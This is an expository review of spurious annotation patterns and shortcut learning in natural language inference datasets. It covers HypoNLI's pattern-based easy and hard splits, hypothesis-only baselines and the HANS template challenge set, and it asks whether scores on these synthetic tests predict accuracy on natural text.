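# Adversarial Examples Built from Spurious Language Patterns, and Whether They Predict Performance on Real Text

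## Spurious patterns and the tests built from them

Text classifiers learn from labelled examples, in which a word, a phrase or a sentence length may occur far more often with one label than with the others, although it does not make that label correct. Such a feature is a *spurious pattern*. If a trained model uses the pattern to decide, the pattern is a *shortcut*. A model with a shortcut can score well on ordinary test data, which contain the same pattern, and then fail on text where the pattern does not hold. To check for this, researchers build *pattern-based adversarial examples*, which are test inputs where a known pattern points to the wrong label. Accuracy on them often falls steeply. It is much less clear whether the drop predicts how the model performs on text that people write for their own purposes, since the test inputs usually differ from such text in more than the pattern.

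### Text classification and natural language inference

In text classification, a model assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, describes an extreme case of a spurious pattern. A popular fake-news corpus pairs 21,417 genuine articles from a single news agency with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The word "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Deleting it, along with duplicates and topic tags, hardly lowered the scores, because the agency's house style also identifies the source. But when Verma tested three models trained on this corpus on LIAR, a separate collection of short fact-checked claims, they ranked true and false claims little better than chance. The change from articles to short claims may explain part of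 the failure.

Much of the research on spurious patterns concerns a different task, *natural language inference* (NLI). The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, the dataset of 570,152 sentence pairs that made the task popular. About 2,500 crowd workers read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote three new ones: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The instructions paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

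### How patterns get into a dataset

A worker who repeatedly has to write three such sentences will probably fall into habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found traces of these habits by counting words under each label. Negations such as "nobody" and "never" are associated with contradiction, since denying the caption is an easy way to write something false. Clauses of purpose or cause are associated with neutral, since they add a plausible detail that the caption does not settle. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment. Some of these patterns may come from the instructions, whose example contains "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". Neutral hypotheses also tend to be long and entailed ones short. *HypoNLI* (2020) shows that longer strings of words can also be associated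 with particular labels.

The patterns are strong enough that a simple word-counting classifier, without access to the premise, picked the right label for 67% of SNLI's test pairs. Always guessing the most frequent label gives 34%. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a later dataset with more varied genres, the same method reached about 53%. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the fault lies in the mix of examples, not in the individual examples.

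Collecting more data in the same way does not help, and *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows why with a short derivation. Suppose a word is at first equally common under two labels. Each time an annotator comes up with an example that pairs the word with the "wrong" label, they discard it with probability *r* and try again. Among the examples that contain the word, the share with the favoured label is then 1/(2 − *r*), which is one half when *r* = 0 and two thirds when *r* = 0.5. This share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so a larger dataset only makes the skew easier to detect.

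Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not remove these patterns either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis also do well on NLI data written by language models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence of a similar skew in the human preference data used to train chatbots, where longer answers are over-represented among those that raters chose.

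### Which patterns count as spurious

Researchers disagree about which correlations count as spurious. Gardner and colleagues include every correlation between a single word and a label in a task that requires understanding language. On their view, a model should not infer sentiment even from "amazing" alone in a film review, because the word can follow a "not" or be sarcastic. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different correlations alike. Suppose that in some set of reviews both "pizza" and "amazing" are associated with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" is the fragile one, since other reviewers may not like pizza. Word counts cannot reveal this difference, so identifying it requires knowledge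 of the task.

Many patterns in NLI fall between these two cases. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) describe a feature by its necessity, which is how likely the label is to change if the feature is removed, and its sufficiency, which is how likely the label is to appear if the feature is added. A director's name in a film review is low on both. The word "not" in a hypothesis is high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because labeling the pair correctly requires taking the word into account, but the word alone does not determine the label.

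To test whether a model relies on a director's name, a researcher can swap in another name and check that the prediction stays the same. Swapping out "not" would often change the correct answer, so a test for that word needs inputs that all contain it but have different labels.

Gardner and colleagues also concede that using "amazing" as a signal is useful if the goal is only to sort film reviews, not to build a machine that understands how people express sentiment. This bears on the value of all these tests, because a shortcut does harm in practice only where the pattern doesn't hold.

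### Why a trained model uses them

A model trained to reduce its errors on labelled examples can learn any feature that predicts the label, including a spurious one. The usual test, on examples held out at random from the same collection, cannot reveal this. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance once the positions changed. It had learned to classify the images by location instead of shape, and both rules give the same answers on the original layout.

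Training can favour a spurious feature even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an artificial task. One input equals the label exactly. Another, the shortcut, agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples but is ten times as large, and 298 further inputs are noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right, then scored below 40% on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Standard training tends towards the smallest weights that still place every training example on the correct side of the decision boundary by a safe margin. A large input needs only a small weight, so the model uses the shortcut for the 90% and fits the remaining 10% by memorising their noise. The result depends on the shortcut's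 larger scale. A single word may well have a comparable advantage over a relation between two sentences, but the paper's proof does not cover that case.

A dataset can contain a spurious pattern that a given model does not use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports 89.4% accuracy on SNLI for a small model trained on both the premise and the hypothesis, and 61.6% for the same architecture trained on the hypothesis alone. It concludes that accuracy up to 61.6% probably rests on spurious correlations. The comparison does not establish this, because the two models were trained separately and the one that sees the premise may get the same items right without relying on those correlations.

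Large language models provide more direct evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all nouns from NLI test items and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each system kept. Systems that answer directly kept 36–72% on MNLI but 14–29% on ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. Memorised test items could have explained the gap, so the researchers also made 368 new items from text that appeared after 1 September 2026. All eight language models kept more of their accuracy on new items in MNLI's style than on new items without its telltale words, and removing the function words that carry those cues reversed this advantage. So current models can exploit the old patterns, but it is less certain how much they do so when the sentence is intact, because deleting the nouns leaves them little else to use.

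### From word counts to a test sentence

Pattern-based tests share three steps: find a pattern, obtain inputs in which it points to the wrong label, and compare accuracy on inputs where the pattern helps and inputs where it does not. To illustrate these steps with an invented example, suppose we have a dataset of 3,000 NLI pairs, 1,000 per label, and count the hypotheses that contain "not".

| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total |
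|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains "not" | 20 | 30 | 150 | 200 |
| does not contain "not" | 980 | 970 | 850 | 2,800 |

Contradiction makes up a third of the dataset but 75% of the hypotheses with "not". The odds of contradiction are 150 to 50, or 3, when the word is present, and 850 to 1,950, or 0.44, when it is absent. Dividing one by the other gives an *odds ratio* of about 6.9. To see whether chance could produce such a skew, Gardner and colleagues use the statistic

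z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the share expected without any pattern and n the number of occurrences. Here z = (0.75 − 0.333)/0.033 = 12.5. A word that occurs eight times, six of them in contradictions, has the same 75% share but a z of only 2.5. That is too little when a researcher screens a vocabulary of 28,000 words, where the threshold is around 5.

The next step is to write the inputs. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "The dogs are not standing still" contains "not" and is entailed. "The dogs are not asleep" would be a poor choice because Gururangan and colleagues found that "sleeping" is also a sign of contradiction in SNLI, so an error could come from either "not" or "asleep". Two more hypotheses are needed for comparison: "The dogs are moving", which is entailed and has no "not", and "The dogs are not moving",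 which contains "not" and is a contradiction.

Suppose a model sees 100 such triples and gets 94 right without the word, 98 when the word points to the right label, and 62 when it points to the wrong one. A model that overlooked "not" would have failed on "The dogs are not moving", so the results fit a shortcut from "not" to contradiction. They do not quite prove it, because "not standing still" also requires a reasoning step that "moving" does not, which may explain part of the 32-point gap between 94 and 62.

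### Where the test inputs come from

The easiest way to obtain inputs is to *select existing examples*. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into pairs that their classifier got right when given only the hypothesis ("easy") and pairs it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three NLI models given both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Selected sentences are as realistic as the dataset, but there may be few of them. In the invented dataset, only 50 of 3,000 pairs would be usable. Selection can also create a new skew. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels.

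Researchers can instead fill in *templates*, which are sentence frames with slots for words from a list. The frame "The [animals] are not [verb]" yields thousands of similar sentences with labels fixed in advance. HANS, a well-known *challenge set* (a test set that probes one suspected weakness), was built this way.

The remaining option is for a person or a language model to *edit or generate text*, by rewriting an existing example or writing a new one. A *counterfactual edit* adds or removes one feature and keeps the rest as close as possible to the original. Edited or generated text is more varied than text from templates, but rewriting can accidentally change the correct label or introduce a new feature.

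The choice of test input can decide the result. Joshi and colleagues used two kinds of input to test one pattern, that hypotheses repeating the premise's words tend to be entailed. RoBERTa-large, a language model they had trained on MNLI, was right on 93.6% of non-entailed pairs with high word overlap selected from MNLI, and on 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS. For the older BERT-base, the figures were 82.5% and 12.9%. HANS sentences also require understanding constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives, so the lower scores reflect both the shortcut and unfamiliar grammar.

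"Adversarial" also describes another kind of test, the *attack*. *TextAttack* (2020), a software toolkit, treats an attack as a search in which a program proposes changes to an input, discards those that break set constraints (on grammar or closeness in meaning, for example), and tries the rest on the model until its prediction changes. Any permitted change can be used, and Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Gym*, give the example of appending "aaaabbbb" to a film review. An attack shows that a small change to a particular input can flip a particular model's prediction, and it usually produces different sentences for each model. A pattern-based test instead starts from a hypothesis about why models fail and can use the same sentences for every model.

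### What "natural" means

Critics of such tests often call the inputs unnatural, which can mean that a sentence is disfluent, mislabelled, or unlikely to occur in use. A sentence can easily have one of these problems without the others. For example, "The dogs are not standing still" is fluent and correctly labelled, but an NLI system in use might hardly ever meet a sentence like it.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) measured fluency and labels separately. It asked 378 people to judge reviews altered by nine word-swapping attacks. Participants judged 60.3% of the altered reviews to be computer-altered. They gave 71.9% of them the original label, compared with 88.8% of untouched reviews. Because people also disagree with the labels of untouched reviews, only about 17 of the 28 points of disagreement on altered reviews should be attributed to the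 attacks. A wrong label matters more than a clumsy sentence because it produces a *false alarm*, in which the test counts the model's correct answer as an error.

Likelihood in use is a property of a whole collection and depends on where the text comes from, so rating single sentences cannot establish it. A *synthetic test* consists of inputs that someone wrote or altered to test a model. *Natural data* is text that people wrote for their own purposes. SNLI is not natural data by this definition, although people wrote its sentences and most are fluent. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, use a looser definition that counts differences between existing corpora as naturally occurring even when researchers commissioned the corpora. The stricter definition matters for spurious patterns because commissioning text creates many of them.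 For example, negation is associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text from more natural conditions, according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021).

### What a score might predict

The strongest claim someone could make from a model's poor score on a synthetic test is about how accurate the model will be in use. That accuracy also depends on how often the pattern points to the wrong answer in real text, which the test doesn't measure. The invented model above scored 62% on inputs where the pattern points to the wrong answer. If it scores 94% on everything else and 1% of real inputs are of this kind, its overall accuracy is 93.7%, and the shortcut hardly matters. If the share is 20%, accuracy drops to 87.6%.

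A low score may also reflect harder test data rather than a lack of robustness. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) compared a model's score on a new kind of text with the score of a model trained on that text. If a model falls from 90 to 75 on new data, but a model trained on those data reaches only 70, the new data are harder. After comparing more than 14,000 combinations of training and test domains, they concluded that challenge sets are useful for diagnosis but tend to overstate how much accuracy models lose under a natural *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on.

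A synthetic test that misjudges models' accuracy on real text could still rank the models correctly, but the correct ranking also depends on how often the misleading pattern occurs. If a rival model scores 80% where "not" misleads and 92% elsewhere, it wins the synthetic test by 18 points, but it is the better choice in use only if more than 10% of real inputs are of the misleading kind. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, described the link between robustness to synthetic shifts and robustness to natural ones as relatively underexplored for language, and cited work on images in which robustness to synthetic shifts brought little or no robustness to natural ones.

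The most modest prediction is about the kind of error, namely that the model will sometimes fail on real text because it took a "not" for a contradiction. This can hold even if the pattern is rare in real text, as long as it occurs. But the shortcut must still affect the model's answers when the text is longer and messier than the short test sentences, since other words may outweigh it, and this can be checked only on natural data.

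## Phrases that give away the label in inference datasets

In SNLI, 78.8% of hypotheses containing "outdoors" are entailments. The share is 95.9% for hypotheses like "A man is outdoors.", which consist of "A", any two words, "outdoors" and a full stop. Crowd workers repeat phrases as well as words, and *HypoNLI* uses an explicit rule to find such phrases in SNLI and MNLI. It then selects existing test items in which the phrases point to the wrong label. Because the test uses these items unchanged, odd wording introduced by the testers cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

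### Finding the patterns

A pattern in *HypoNLI* is a sequence of up to three words from the hypothesis, with gaps of at most three words between them. Punctuation marks count as words. The phrase above becomes "A # # outdoors .", where each # stands for any one word. For a pattern *b* and a label *l*, the rule uses the conditional probability

p(l|b) = count(b, l) / count(b),

where count(b) is the number of training hypotheses that contain the pattern and count(b, l) is the number of those with label *l*. A pattern qualifies if p(l|b) exceeds a threshold λ for some label and at least 50 training items contain the pattern. Without this minimum, every phrase that occurs only once would qualify with a probability of 1. To build their test sets, the researchers set λ to 0.8 for SNLI and to 0.7 for MNLI, where the patterns are weaker. Longer phrases added little: at λ = 0.5, the three-word patterns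 already covered 95.4% of those found with up to five words and gaps of up to five.

Many of the patterns are easy to explain. "Nobody # # ." (99.8% contradiction) contains a negation, and "in # bed" (94.2%) rules out most of the activities that people photograph. "Tall human" is harder to explain. It occurs in at least 500 training hypotheses, 99.7% of them neutral, and may well come from the habits of a few prolific workers. In MNLI, 92.4% of hypotheses with "There are no" are contradictions, but the strongest of the common entailment patterns, "It # possible", indicates entailment only 71.7% of the time.

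### Other ways to score a pattern

Conditional probability is one of several possible scores. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

PMI(b, l) = log [p(b, l) / (p(b) p(l))] = log [p(l|b) / p(l)].

In SNLI the three labels are about equally common, so p(l) is nearly constant and PMI ranks patterns just as p(l|b) does. Neither score takes account of how often a pattern occurs. Gururangan and colleagues compensated by adding 100 to every count, which pulls the scores of rare words towards zero. The z-statistic that Gardner and colleagues use has the count built in. Four invented patterns, in a dataset with three equally common labels, show how the rankings differ:

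| Pattern | Occurrences | Share with favoured label | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very rare phrase | 4 | 100% | 1.10 | 2.8 |
| strong phrase | 50 | 96% | 1.06 | 9.4 |
| weak phrase | 50 | 50% | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| common word | 10,000 | 40% | 0.18 | 14.1 |

PMI and conditional probability rank the very rare phrase first, even though it occurs only four times, which is little evidence. The z-statistic ranks the common word first, but a classifier that relied on that word alone would be wrong 60% of the time. SNLI has many such words. Gardner and colleagues found that "for" and "to" had the highest z for neutral, and a ranking by PMI would miss them. These slight skews can still affect a model. Gardner and colleagues tested ALBERT, a language model trained on SNLI, by giving it a single word as its entire input. Words with a high z raised the probability of their favoured label by 8 to 15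 points compared with words with a low z.

A high conditional probability makes sense for building a test, because the pattern has to be strong enough for a model to rely on it. At λ = 0.8, a phrase with only 50 occurrences has a z of at least 7. The rule is much less reliable at λ = 0.5. A phrase that occurs 50 times, just over half of them with the same label, has a z of about 2.5, and chance alone will produce some phrases like this among many thousands of candidates. With the same share, a phrase would need about 200 occurrences to reach the z threshold of 5 that Gardner and colleagues' correction implies for SNLI's vocabulary.

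The z-statistic also works as a routine check on new data. *CKBP v2* (2023), which presents a test set of commonsense statements, applies it to 3,852 vocabulary items and flags 83. It sets the base rate p₀ to each label's share of the whole set, since the labels need not be balanced.

A search finds only the kinds of pattern it allows, whatever score it uses. *GrASP* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues, 2022), a software library for pattern search, can also include word classes and groups of related words in its patterns. It ranks patterns by information gain, which is how much knowing whether a pattern is present reduces uncertainty about the label. In a sample of SNLI, it found a pattern made up of a noun, a form of "be" and either "outside" or "outdoors", which is 97% precise for entailment. This figure is not comparable with *HypoNLI*'s 95.9%, because the sample contained no neutral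 hypotheses and guessing would already be right half the time.

### Classifiers that never see the premise

To measure how well the patterns predict the label, *HypoNLI* trained a small neural network on the patterns alone, using λ = 0.5. It chose the right label for 64.4% of SNLI's test items, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most frequent label. With only single-word patterns, it reached 60.2%. A classifier that sees every word of the hypothesis reached 67.2%, so the patterns account for about nine tenths of its gain over guessing. On MNLI, the pattern classifier reached 52.9%, about the same as the classifier with the full hypothesis.

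A classifier can score well without the premise for reasons other than careless annotation. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained hypothesis-only classifiers on ten datasets and, on six, beat a baseline that always guesses the most frequent label. The largest gain was on SNLI, from 34.3% to 69.0%. In another dataset, whose hypotheses state properties of things mentioned in the premise, the classifier reached 86.6% against a baseline of 65.4%. It did so partly through knowledge of the world, which is part of understanding language. For example, it could tell that "Experts were sentient" is probably true and "The campaign was sentient" probably false. In a third dataset, automatic word replacement had left many of the false hypotheses ungrammatical, and the classifier seems to have used the bad grammar, a plainly spurious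 cue.

Data written by language models have their own patterns. According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, classifiers trained on hypotheses from one language model do much better on hypotheses from other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models share some of these patterns.

A low score can also be misread. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two large language models scored only 21–29% when shown the hypothesis alone, and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple patterns. The scores would support that conclusion if the models had been trained on the dataset, but they were only prompted, so they had no chance to learn which phrases its annotators favoured.

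### Easy and hard items

*HypoNLI* next sorts real test items by their patterns. An item is *easy* if every pattern in its hypothesis points to the correct label, and *hard* if every pattern points to a wrong one. Items with no patterns, or with patterns of both kinds, belong to neither set. For the premise "Two cats playing on the bed together", the hypothesis "The dogs are playing on the bed." is easy because the correct label is contradiction, which "bed ." goes with in 83.2% of cases.

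*HypoNLI* gives the sizes of the "easy and hard" sets for SNLI as 327 and 1,760, but the order must be a mistake. With λ = 0.8, each pattern agrees with the label in more than 80% of the training items that contain it, so easy items should far outnumber hard ones. If the numbers are swapped, easy items make up 84% of the two sets combined. A later paper by the same group, *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), confirms this by listing about 370 hard items for the part of MNLI where *HypoNLI* gives 371 and 1,085. SNLI therefore has 327 hard items, 3.3% of its 9,824 test items.

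Gururangan and colleagues' hard set, SNLI-hard, is much larger and contains the 3,261 items that a classifier got wrong. The table gives accuracy on all these sets for four models, from InferSent, a 2017 network that encodes each sentence separately, to RoBERTa.

| Model | Easy | Hard | SNLI-hard | All test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 97.2% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 84.5% |
| ESIM | 97.7% | 68.2% | 75.2% | 87.6% |
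| BERT | 98.2% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 90.5% |
| RoBERTa | 98.9% | 75.8% | 82.7% | 91.7% |

SNLI-hard is a milder test than the hard items in *HypoNLI*, which all contain a misleading clue. SNLI-hard consists of items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and the classifier can get an item wrong because the hypothesis contains no clue to the label.

Comparing hard items with easy ones exaggerates the damage from misleading patterns, since patterns also help on the easy items. The figures imply that RoBERTa got about 90.7% of the remaining 7,737 items right. Compared with that, its accuracy was 15 points lower on items with misleading patterns and 8 points higher on items with helpful ones. If RoBERTa did as well on the hard items as on the easy ones, it would get about 76 more items right, which would raise its accuracy on the whole test set only from 91.7% to 92.5%.

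The hard set also adds little to a ranking of models. Liu and colleagues trained ten models on MNLI and reported their accuracy on the ordinary evaluation data and on the 371 hard items. Nine of the ten rank in the same order on both. The exception is RoBERTa-large, which is best on the ordinary data but third on the hard items, where it trails the leader by 2.5 points, or nine items.

### Training without the patterns

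If the patterns cause the errors on hard items, a model trained without them should do better there. The *HypoNLI* researchers removed every training item that contained a pattern, balanced the labels and retrained the older models. For comparison, they trained the same models on random samples of equal size. The results for InferSent on SNLI were:

| Training data | Share of data | All test items | Easy | Hard | Gap |
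|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 100% | 84.5% | 97.2% | 58.9% | 38.3 |
| no patterns, λ = 0.8 | 67.4% | 82.9% | 90.4% | 60.0% | 30.4 |
| random sample | 67.4% | 83.5% | 96.9% | 56.6% | 40.3 |
| no patterns, λ = 0.5 | 4.0% | 66.9% | 64.6% | 56.0% | 8.6 |
| random sample | 4.0% | 76.4% | 93.8% | 48.7% | 45.1 |

At λ = 0.5, the accuracy gap between easy and hard items was 8.6 points, compared with 45.1 for the random sample. Four fifths of this narrowing came from accuracy on easy items being 29.2 points lower, and the rest from accuracy on hard items being 7.3 points higher. Overall accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 76.4% for the random sample, and even on hard items the model did worse than one trained on all the data. Part of the reason must be that the loose threshold discarded 96% of the training set, including items whose only "pattern" may be a chance skew.

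Milder removal works slightly better. At λ = 0.7, InferSent reached 61.5% on the hard items, 2.6 points more than with all the data, but lost 3.6 points on the whole test set. It answered about nine more hard items correctly, but about 350 fewer items overall. ESIM at λ = 0.8 had the best result, gaining 2.7 points on the hard items and losing 1.4 overall.

Gururangan and colleagues warned that removing easy items may also remove useful knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. *HypoNLI* answers that most of its patterns are phrases, so the single words still appear elsewhere in the data, except perhaps at λ = 0.5. Gardner and colleagues note that filtering could completely remove a word like "nobody", which almost always appears with the contradiction label in SNLI. A model trained on such data would lose the shortcut but also have little chance to learn how the word works.

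Researchers can also keep all the data and change the training. *HypoNLI* trains a second classifier to predict the label from InferSent's encoding of the hypothesis, while training the encoder to make that prediction fail. With extra weight on selected items, accuracy rose from 58.9% to 67.3% on hard items but fell by 19 points on easy items and 3.6 points overall. The procedure adjusted the weights according to the gap between easy and hard items in the development data, so a smaller gap on the test set is close to what the model was trained to produce. It is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons better in general.

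Stronger models gain even less. Liu and colleagues gave less weight to the MNLI training items that a hypothesis-only model could easily label, and BERT's accuracy on the 371 hard items rose from 73.9% to 74.7%. Basing the weights on sentence length instead raised it to 75.2%, so the gain may have nothing to do with the phrases. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports a method that combines the main model's predictions during training with those of a hypothesis-only model, so the main model learns little from items that the hypothesis alone gives away. The method lowered a measure of agreement with the biased model from 49.9% to 45.0%. The main giveaways for contradiction were still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

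### Other explanations for the gap

Easy and hard items are different sentences, so the hard ones could be harder for reasons other than the patterns. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) tested models on samples of nearly 300 items each from Gururangan and colleagues' easy and hard sets. RoBERTa, trained for NLI, scored 98.9% on the easy sample and 83.1% on the hard one. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 96.3% and 85.6%. If GPT-4o had not learned SNLI's patterns, its 10.7-point gap would roughly measure how much harder the hard items are for other reasons, and would account for about two thirds of RoBERTa's 15.8-point gap. But GPT-4o's training data may have included SNLI, so the true share could be smaller.

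The hard items also contain patterns that give away the label. A crude method that ranks hypotheses by how many words and phrases they share with the premise scored 44.6% on Ignatev and colleagues' hard sample and 39.1% on the easy one, so selecting against one kind of clue had left a sample in which this overlap was a better guide to the label.

Some hard items may also be mislabeled, including one that *HypoNLI* gives as an example. The premise describes a "bare-chested man" fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis describes "a gentleman with no chest hair" wrangling his way through one. The SNLI label is entailment, although "no" is associated with contradiction and "his way" with neutral. But a bare-chested man is a man without a shirt, and he may well have chest hair. Neutral is arguably the right label, and a model that chose it would be marked wrong.

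It is unclear how common such cases are. Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018), in *Grounded Textual Entailment*, checked the labels of 527 SNLI test pairs, 176 of them from SNLI-hard. They judged 16% of the contradiction labels to be wrong in the whole sample and 10% in the hard part. The shares for entailment and neutral labels were lower, and nearly the same in the hard part as in the whole sample. Wrong contradiction labels may be less common in the hard part because many of them agree with the pattern, as when a worker asked to write a contradiction writes something merely unrelated. If so, wrong labels would raise accuracy on easy items more than they lower it on hard ones.

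*HypoNLI*'s hard set is a tenth the size of SNLI-hard and more sensitive to random labeling errors. If 2% of labels were wrong at random, about 35 of its 327 items would have patterns that actually point to the right answer.

Disputable labels probably account for a large share of the errors that strong models still make. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, labeled differently from the official answer, and found room for interpretation in every one. *MERGE* (2025) found high disagreement among annotators on about two thirds of the 30 SNLI and MNLI items that all of its models got wrong. Neither study separates easy from hard items, so they do not show how much of *HypoNLI*'s gap comes from disagreement.

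The gap also leaves open whether a model relies on the pattern. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) rewrote premises so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. RoBERTa's predictions mostly followed the new premises, but *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) finds that this depends on the task and the dataset.

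### From SNLI to other text

The hard items are unaltered but not natural data, because crowd workers wrote them to fit a given label. This affects how often the patterns mislead. In SNLI's test set, they mislead in 327 of the 2,087 easy and hard items (16%), because phrases tend to go with the same labels there as in the training set. People who write for their own purposes have no label in mind. If a pattern such as "in bed" were unrelated to the label in their text, and the three labels were equally common, it would mislead in two thirds of the cases where it occurred. RoBERTa's accuracy on items with patterns would then fall from 95% to about 83%, assuming it still scored 98.9% on easy items and 75.8% on hard ones.

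The overall loss would depend on how often the phrases occur. Easy and hard items make up 21% of SNLI's test set, but phrases like "A # # outdoors ." suit photo captions and may be rare in other kinds of text.

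## The HANS test and its template sentences

The phrases in *HypoNLI* reveal the label without the premise, but a model can also use a shortcut that depends on how the two sentences relate. In MNLI, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from its premise is usually entailed, so a model could label most such pairs correctly without working out who did what to whom. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested for this shortcut with HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates.

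### Three rules that usually work

McCoy and colleagues suspected NLI models of following three rules. Each rule accepts some hypotheses that the premise does not entail:

| Rule | A premise entails every hypothesis that is... | Premise | Wrongly accepted hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| lexical overlap | made up of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| subsequence | an unbroken string of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
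| constituent | a complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule, which is a special case of the overlap rule. The counts from MNLI's training data are nested in the same way, so they should not be added up:

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
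| subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The odds of entailment are about 8 to 1 when the premise contains every word of the hypothesis and about 1 to 2 otherwise, an odds ratio of about 17. The 261 exceptions may do little to stop a model from learning the overlap rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis drops, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn to treat dropped negations as contradictions and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

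The pattern is strong, but the 2,419 pairs make up only 0.6% of the training set. This count leaves out pairs that share most of their words, which may also reinforce the rule.

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, repeated the count and got similar numbers, 2,139 and 241. They also showed that a skew in the training data can cause the failure. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open language model, on MNLI and then on pairs that another copy of Llama had written. When they chose these pairs so that all the entailed ones had full overlap and none of the others did, accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs fell towards zero. Random samples of the Llama-written pairs had no consistent effect, although 3.9% of their entailed pairs had full overlap, compared with 1.6% in MNLI.

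### From template to sentence pair

HANS has ten templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each of the 30 templates produced 1,000 pairs. One of the subsequence templates is

The N₁ P the N₂ V. → The N₂ V.

where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. To fill it by hand, take "judge" for N₁, "near" for P, "tourists" for N₂ and "shouted" for V. The premise becomes "The judge near the tourists shouted" and the hypothesis "The tourists shouted". The subsequence rule accepts this hypothesis because its words stand next to each other in the premise. But it was the judge who shouted, so the label is non-entailment, whichever words fill the slots. With ten nouns, four prepositions and five verbs, this template alone would yield 10 × 9 × 4 × 5 = 1,800 different pairs.

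Another template joins the two nouns with "and", as in the premise "The judge and the tourists thanked the author", paired with the hypothesis "The tourists thanked the author". Here the rule gives the right answer, so a model can't do well on HANS by rejecting every hypothesis that repeats part of its premise.

McCoy and colleagues restricted the word lists so that every noun would be a plausible subject or object of the verbs it appears with. Otherwise the templates would produce pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", and a model could label the pair as non-entailment just because the second sentence is absurd. They also required each verb to occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each grammatical role that the template needs. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but it would be unfair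 to expect a model to label this pair correctly if "believed" only appeared in its training data with a person as its object.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. The scoring counts a model's answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" as non-entailment.

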